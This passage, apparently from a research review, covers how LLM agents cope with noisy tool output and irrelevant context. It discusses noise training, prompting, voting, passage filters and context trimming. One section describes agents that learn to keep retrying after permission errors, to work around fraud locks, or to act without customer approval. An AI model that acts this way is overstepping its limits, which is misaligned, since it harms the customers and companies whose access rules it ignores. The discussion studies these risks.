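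*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) also found that too much noise interferes with learning. In its experiments, tools returned an error message at random while a 3-billion-parameter model trained. Occasional failures made little difference to the final success rate, but when 10% of calls failed, training became slower and less stable. At that rate, an attempt with 20 calls has an 88% chance of including at least one failure.

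The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes using this kind of training on a much larger model, with 560 billion parameters. The developers added noise gradually and reported a substantial improvement under imperfect conditions. This shows that the method is usable at scale, but it isn't an independent replication, because both projects involve Meituan.

### How similar are practice and test?

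The noise in NoisyAgent's training closely resembles the noise in its test. The same categories appear in both, language models wrote both, and several researchers worked on both projects. According to the appendix, the training tasks came from τ²-bench and VitaBench, the benchmarks used for testing, but the main text describes synthetic environments. If the appendix is right, some of the improvement from training may reflect familiarity with the tasks. Familiarity with the noise could explain why noise training beat clean training, but familiarity with the tasks wouldn't.

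*AgentRobustBench* has a better test of transfer to unfamiliar noise. It used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool calls with 16 kinds of alteration, including typos, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. The tests also covered runtime errors, such as a tool timing out, which were left out of training. The table compares the noise-trained model with the original model and two others trained on clean examples. The last three columns are robustness gaps in percentage points.

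| Training | Clean accuracy | Extra tools | Misleading descriptions | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 59.8 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
| Clean reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Noisy reinforcement learning | 64.3 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |

Training with altered examples reduced the gap on runtime errors by 27% compared with clean reinforcement learning, although the model had never trained on such errors. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the benefit to be limited to the kinds of noise in the training data.

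But the original model already had a gap of 23.7 points, about the same as after noise training. Clean fine-tuning had made the model much more fragile, leaving it with an accuracy of about 2% after a runtime error. Clean reinforcement learning may also have made it more fragile, but each gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the increase in the gap could be due to chance. These results support the claim that clean training can make models more fragile, at least when a tool fails. They also suggest that the training method matters, since reinforcement learning did far less harm than fine-tuning.

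Training with extra tools, however, gave no improvement over clean reinforcement learning, which the researchers attribute to the model's small size. The extra tools were either duplicates with the right tool's name or similar tools that didn't fit the request. Five of the six kinds were duplicates, which can make it unclear which entry is correct, so the result is weaker evidence about tools that are simply irrelevant.

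Training with noise also helped much more when it included the kind of noise being tested. Accuracy with misleading descriptions was 18.8% after reinforcement learning on clean inputs. It was 23.0% after training with only typos, paraphrases and extra tools, and 30.3% after training on a set of the same size that included misleading descriptions.

### Distraction or failure to act?

Chen and colleagues don't report gains separately for each kind of noise, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from ignoring irrelevant text. Tool failures leave more room for improvement, because they did far more harm than irrelevant padding in tests by Wang and colleagues.

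Chen and colleagues' detailed example also involves tool failures. A customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders, and the shop's software sometimes returns errors or corrupted data. The untrained model finds both items and gets the customer's confirmation, but then recommends desk lamps and discusses student discounts instead of processing the return. The model trained with noise returns both items.

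The noise-trained model succeeded on 23 shop tasks that the untrained model failed. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered the right information but never took the final action. This looks more like losing track of the task than believing an irrelevant document. The untrained model also had no reinforcement learning at all, so reinforcement learning on clean inputs might have fixed many of the same failures.

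The drop in tool calls is more specific to noise training. In the noisy shop, the untrained model made 13.9 calls per task, the clean-trained model 13.7 and the noise-trained model 11.4. On clean tasks, the three differed much less. The noise-trained model also wrote about twice as much to the customer, with or without noise, which costs more and may annoy people who want a short answer.

*AgentRobustBench* shows more clearly what changed in its model. On tests with runtime errors, failures fell from 808 after clean training to 702 after noise training. Failures in which the model gave up without another call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures in which it made a wrong call rose from 428 to about 460. The model had become more persistent, and this sometimes led to success. Persistence helps when a tool breaks, but it doesn't require the model to recognise irrelevant text.

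### Surprises that matter

Persistence can also be a mistake. *AgentRobustBench* includes errors with the codes 401 and 403, which normally mean that the caller hasn't logged in or doesn't have permission. The benchmark treats these errors as temporary faults, so a model earns full credit if it tries again with the correct tool. In a real company, the agent might be trying again to open records it has no right to see.

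NoisyAgent's training has a similar weakness. The agent has to notice some of the noise, such as a failed call, to recover from it. But the noise never gives it a good reason to abandon or change the task. A real shop's software might report that the customer has already received a refund, or that the account is locked because of suspected fraud. An agent that has only seen strange messages as obstacles could learn to work around these too.

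The argument about clean training also applies in reverse. If every surprise in training is a fault, an agent has no reason to check whether a surprise is important. Chen and colleagues didn't test for this. The drop in tool calls may mean that the agent stopped making only pointless calls, or that it also stopped making checks that would occasionally reveal a problem.

These methods may have drawbacks. The model that Kovalenko and Redchych taught to decline unsuitable tools also became more likely to act without the customer's approval. Freed and colleagues warn that their agent discards information that doesn't affect its current reward, even though another task might depend on it.

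A developer could guard against this by including important surprises in the training tasks and rewarding the agent for stopping or asking the customer when one appears. The harmless and important messages would need to look alike, with some permission errors that clear on a second attempt and others that are real refusals. Otherwise the agent could learn to tell them apart by their wording without considering what they mean for the task.

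## What can be done without retraining?

Most people who build on a commercial model can't retrain it as they like. They can still change the prompt, ask for several answers and compare them, or control what enters the context.

### Instructions, examples and votes

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Shi and colleagues told a model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" before giving it school maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Its accuracy with step-by-step prompting rose from 72.4% to 77.8%. An instruction just to solve school maths problems made little difference.

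Adding an irrelevant fact to the worked example in the prompt also helped, raising accuracy to 76.8%. In the original example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more, and the solution adds them up. The new version adds that Liz has 4 peaches, which the solution leaves out. Using the instruction as well raised accuracy only to 78.1%, so the two remedies overlap a lot. Neither lowered accuracy on ordinary problems by more than 1.5 points.

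Voting worked much better. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each problem and took the most common one, which raised accuracy to 88.1%. With voting, the model scored 96.0% on the clean problems, so the robustness gap fell from 22.6 points to 7.9.

Voting helps when distraction is occasional. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over 20 independent answers will be right about 81% of the time. If a stronger distractor reverses those odds, the vote will be right only 19% of the time, compared with 40% for a single answer. In the maths test, at least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of problems, yet the best method with voting solved every version of only 45 of the 100 original problems. Voting also requires generating 20 answers, and an agent would have to vote before it acts, because a later vote can't undo an action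 such as issuing a refund.

These results come from 2022 models. Lee and colleagues tested reasoning models with a prompt designed to help them find and use information in a large document collection. The table shows simple averages of the eleven NoisyBench scores before and after adding this prompt.

| Model | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.6 → 46.6 | 43.0 → 42.8 | 34.4 → 35.5 |
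| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.2 → 39.7 | 37.2 → 34.0 | 26.8 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.6 → 52.8 | 53.7 → 54.1 | 50.3 → 50.9 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that prompting rarely improves robustness and often makes performance worse. The prompt did little for the two Qwen models, but "often" overstates the harm, since the ordinary mean fell in only two of the nine cases and the harmonic mean in four. The DeepSeek model's gain with hard negatives came mostly from the questions about self-awareness and survival instinct, while its score on the airline task fell from 22 to 10. The prompt was also quite different from a plain instruction to ignore irrelevant text, so the experiment doesn't show whether such an instruction still helps.

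Worked examples in the prompt can also lower a model's scores. When Yoran and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B random passages with its questions, it averaged 35.0 across five sets of questions if the worked examples had no passages, but 25.2 if each example came with Google's top result. Alternating top results with low-ranked ones in the examples raised the average only to 26.5. Examples with useful passages seem to encourage a model to use whatever passage it gets, much as clean training can.

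### Checking the answer against the passage

Yoran and colleagues also built a filter that needs no access to the model's weights. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without it.
2. A much smaller model reads the passage alongside the question and the first answer, and estimates the probability that the passage supports that answer.
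3. If the probability is at least 50%, the system keeps the answer that used the passage. Otherwise it uses the other one.

For a question with several steps, the passages must support the answer at every step. One test question is who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*, and the search returns a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the check should fail and the system should answer from the model's memory instead.

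The table shows accuracy on ordinary searches, questions that combine several facts, and questions that need common sense, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a black rhinoceros. The worked examples had no passages.

| Questions | No passage | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searches | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
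| Several facts | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Common sense | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |

The filter removed all the harm from random passages. But on questions that combine several facts, it also cut the benefit of a good search by two thirds, from 24.0 points to 7.9.

To find out why, Yoran and colleagues read cases in which the filter had rejected a passage that led to a correct answer. In about half, the passage did support the answer and the filter was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the answer didn't follow from the passage alone. A strict check for support will reject an answer that combines information from the passage with something the model learned in training.

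Whether such a filter is worthwhile depends on how good the search is. Suppose that a model answers 40% of questions correctly from memory, 80% with a useful passage and 20% with a distractor. The filter catches 90% of distractors but also discards 30% of useful passages. For 100 questions with one passage each, the change in the number of correct answers is:

distractors caught × 0.2 − useful passages discarded × 0.4

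If 70 of the passages are useful, the filter removes 27 distractors and 21 useful passages. This gains 5.4 correct answers and loses 8.4, so the total falls from 62 to 59. If only 30 are useful, it removes 63 distractors and 9 useful passages, and the total rises from 38 to 47. With these numbers, the filter increases the number of correct answers only when fewer than 60% of the passages are useful. A stricter filter removes more distractors but also more useful passages.

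### When the filter is a language model

Using a more capable language model as the filter could improve it, but that model can misjudge a distractor's relevance just as the model receiving the filtered text can. Amiraz and colleagues found that the same passages tended to mislead different models, so the filter may well fail on the passages that cause trouble.

Summarising documents can make this worse, because a distractor that the model includes in its summary looks as though it was chosen for a reason. A stray instruction in a document could likewise end up in the agent's own notes, where separating data from instructions would no longer help.

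Lee and colleagues tested three methods in which a language model tries to improve the context. One repeatedly rewrites the prompt, another builds up notes from earlier problems, and the third maintains a playbook of advice. Google's Gemini 3 did the rewriting. None of the methods noticeably improved robustness on NoisyBench. Lee and colleagues say the methods removed only some of the noise and sometimes discarded necessary information. They blame the editing model's own vulnerability to noise, but they didn't test this explanation by giving the editor clean inputs. The methods also mainly refine the guidance that accompanies a problem, so their failure is weak evidence about whether deleting irrelevant text would help.

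A language model can sometimes filter out irrelevant context well. Yoran and colleagues' checker, which has only 407 million parameters, rejected random passages almost perfectly, but it had a narrow question to answer and those passages were easy to reject.

### Trimming an agent's history

Much of the clutter in an agent's context is old tool output, which software can delete by age without judging its meaning. *Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft with GPT-5 and the company's own accounting software. The agent had to split each of 50 hotel bills into separate expenses until $0.00 remained. Every action returned a long description of the form on the screen.

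| Context | Bills completed | Tokens used | Outdated information | Stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 1.48 million | 34 | 9 |
| Last five tool calls | 79.0% | 0.54 million | 6 | 18 |
| Last five and a summary | 91.6% | 0.55 million | 4 | 3 |

The last two columns count failures over five runs of all 50 bills. With the full history, the agent often acted on an old version of the form. Deleting old outputs mostly fixed this, but the agent then lost track of what remained and stopped early twice as often. Adding a short summary of recently deleted steps fixed this second problem. The old forms had once been relevant, so these results are evidence about outdated information more than about distractors.

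Trimming an agent's context doesn't always raise its success rate. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) gave agents 500 software bugs to fix and replaced tool outputs more than ten turns old with a short placeholder, while keeping the agents' reasoning and actions. This roughly halved the cost in four of five set-ups. Success rates changed by −4.0 to +2.8 percentage points, and summaries written by a language model did no better overall. The only statistically significant changes in success were losses. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning fixed 40.4% of the bugs with its full history, 36.4% with placeholders and 31.4% with summaries.

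*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison. It tested eight ways of managing context with Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B on everyday app tasks, office work and telecoms support. The table gives each method's average success rate over all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent reads | Success |
|---|---|
| Full history | 62.4% |
| Last five steps | 59.1% |
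| Latest step and four found by search | 41.1% |
| History with about 70% of tokens removed | 54.8% |
| History compressed by a language model | 63.9% |
| Whole steps chosen by a trained scorer | 46.2% |
| Outputs pruned to fit the agent's stated focus | 69.0% |
| CarryOn | 75.7% |

Four of the seven alternatives did worse than keeping everything. An agent may need a detail long after it first appears. In one payment task, the agent looked up colleagues' account details at step 9 and used them at step 33. CarryOn splits old outputs into small pieces, such as individual records, and a small trained model chooses which ones the agent sees at each step. The rest stay in an archive and can be shown again later, which happened with at least one piece in 40% of runs. The agent also keeps a short note of what it has done and what remains.

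The note seems to matter more than the trained selector. With Claude on the app tasks, removing the note lowered success from 79.8% to 66.1%. Replacing the trained selector with one that picked the most recent pieces lowered success to 76.2%, a difference of six tasks out of 168 in a single run. Li and colleagues trained a separate selector for each benchmark, so CarryOn needs training data even though it avoids retraining the agent.

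Shortening the history can lower success when most of it is useful. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), nine older models did tasks such as keeping track of account balances over many steps. Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and 50% with a shortened one. These tasks had little clutter to remove, so shortening the history mainly removed the model's record of its own work. Pruning also lowered success in one of the three simulated environments in *LUMINA* (2026).

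### Starting again with a fresh context

Search agents often use a more drastic method. When the context passes a set length, the software deletes every earlier search and result, and the agent starts again from the question. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a report on a medical search agent, found that this raised scores by about 10 points on both the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, a test of hard questions whose answers are on the web. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, uses the same method when testing its largest model, clearing the context at 95,000 tokens.

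Restarting an agent without its old text may help partly because the agent searches more. On 200 BrowseComp questions, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports 66.0% accuracy with restarts and 57.0% with summaries, but the agent took 302 steps with restarts and 131 with summaries. A restart also gives an agent that began with a bad plan another chance, even if the old text wasn't distracting.

Other comparisons are less favourable to restarts. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), a large Qwen model averaged 60.3% over three benchmarks with restarts and 59.3% to 60.7% with three kinds of summary. On BrowseComp, restarts cut the share of questions left unanswered from about 38% to 17%, but inconclusive searches rose from under 5% to 19%. In *AgentSwing* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 58.0 on BrowseComp with restarts and 48.5 with summaries, but summaries did slightly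 better on a set of difficult academic questions.

Deleting a model's own reasoning can also be wasteful. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) found that deleting it made the model work through the whole problem again at every tool call, so the system now keeps the reasoning until the user sends a new message.

Another option is to give each subtask to a separate agent that starts with only the material for that subtask. This method scored highest in the *Step 3.5 Flash* comparison, but it also used the most steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from cleaner contexts.

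### Leaving text out or learning to ignore it

Removing irrelevant text might help even if a model could ignore it perfectly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) blocked models from attending to anything except the evidence and the question. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% when 30,000 blocked tokens separated the evidence from the question, which suggests that length lowers accuracy even without distraction.

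*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes this reading. Blocking the tokens leaves a long gap in the text's position numbers, which never occurs in training. In a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, accuracy was 96–99% without blocking and 48–54% with it, so blocking caused most of the errors in that test. Neutral text can still lower accuracy, though. Blank space lowered a small Qwen model's score on a general knowledge test from 59.1% to 36.0%, and long passages of Shakespeare made much larger models worse at maths.

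Leaving out irrelevant text works most reliably when a simple rule can identify it. Software can withhold another customer's chat, an outdated form or a tool the user isn't allowed to use, so that none of it can affect the answer. Rules work less well when relevance depends on meaning. A passage about Bonn's years as a capital may answer one question about Germany but be a distractor for another, so a filter has to judge relevance in much the same way as the model. If the material might matter later, archiving it is safer than deleting it.

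### Combining these methods with noise training

All these methods could be used with a noise-trained model, but hardly anyone has tested the combinations. Yoran and colleagues applied their filter only to prompted models, not to the model they had trained on a mixture of passages. Lee and colleagues compared prompting, context engineering and training as alternatives. The main exception is search guided by a step-checking model, which improved the best model that Yang and colleagues trained with distractors. No one has tested masking intrusion heads in a noise-trained model.

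The benefits of filtering and noise training may not be additive. In the filter example where only 30 of 100 passages are useful, suppose noise training reduces the harm from each distractor from 20 percentage points to 5. The filter would still catch 63 distractors, but this would save only about 3.2 correct answers, while discarding 9 useful passages would still lose 3.6. The filter would therefore slightly reduce the trained model's accuracy, although it gained the original model nine correct answers.

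Yoran and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Random passages barely harmed their noise-trained model, so filtering them out could help very little. But on questions that combine several facts, the model scored 66.9 with Google's top result, against 42.2 for a copy trained and tested without passages, and a strict filter might lose much of that gain. Rules that delete obviously outdated or unrelated text suit noise training better, because they discard less evidence and still reduce the compute that long tasks need.
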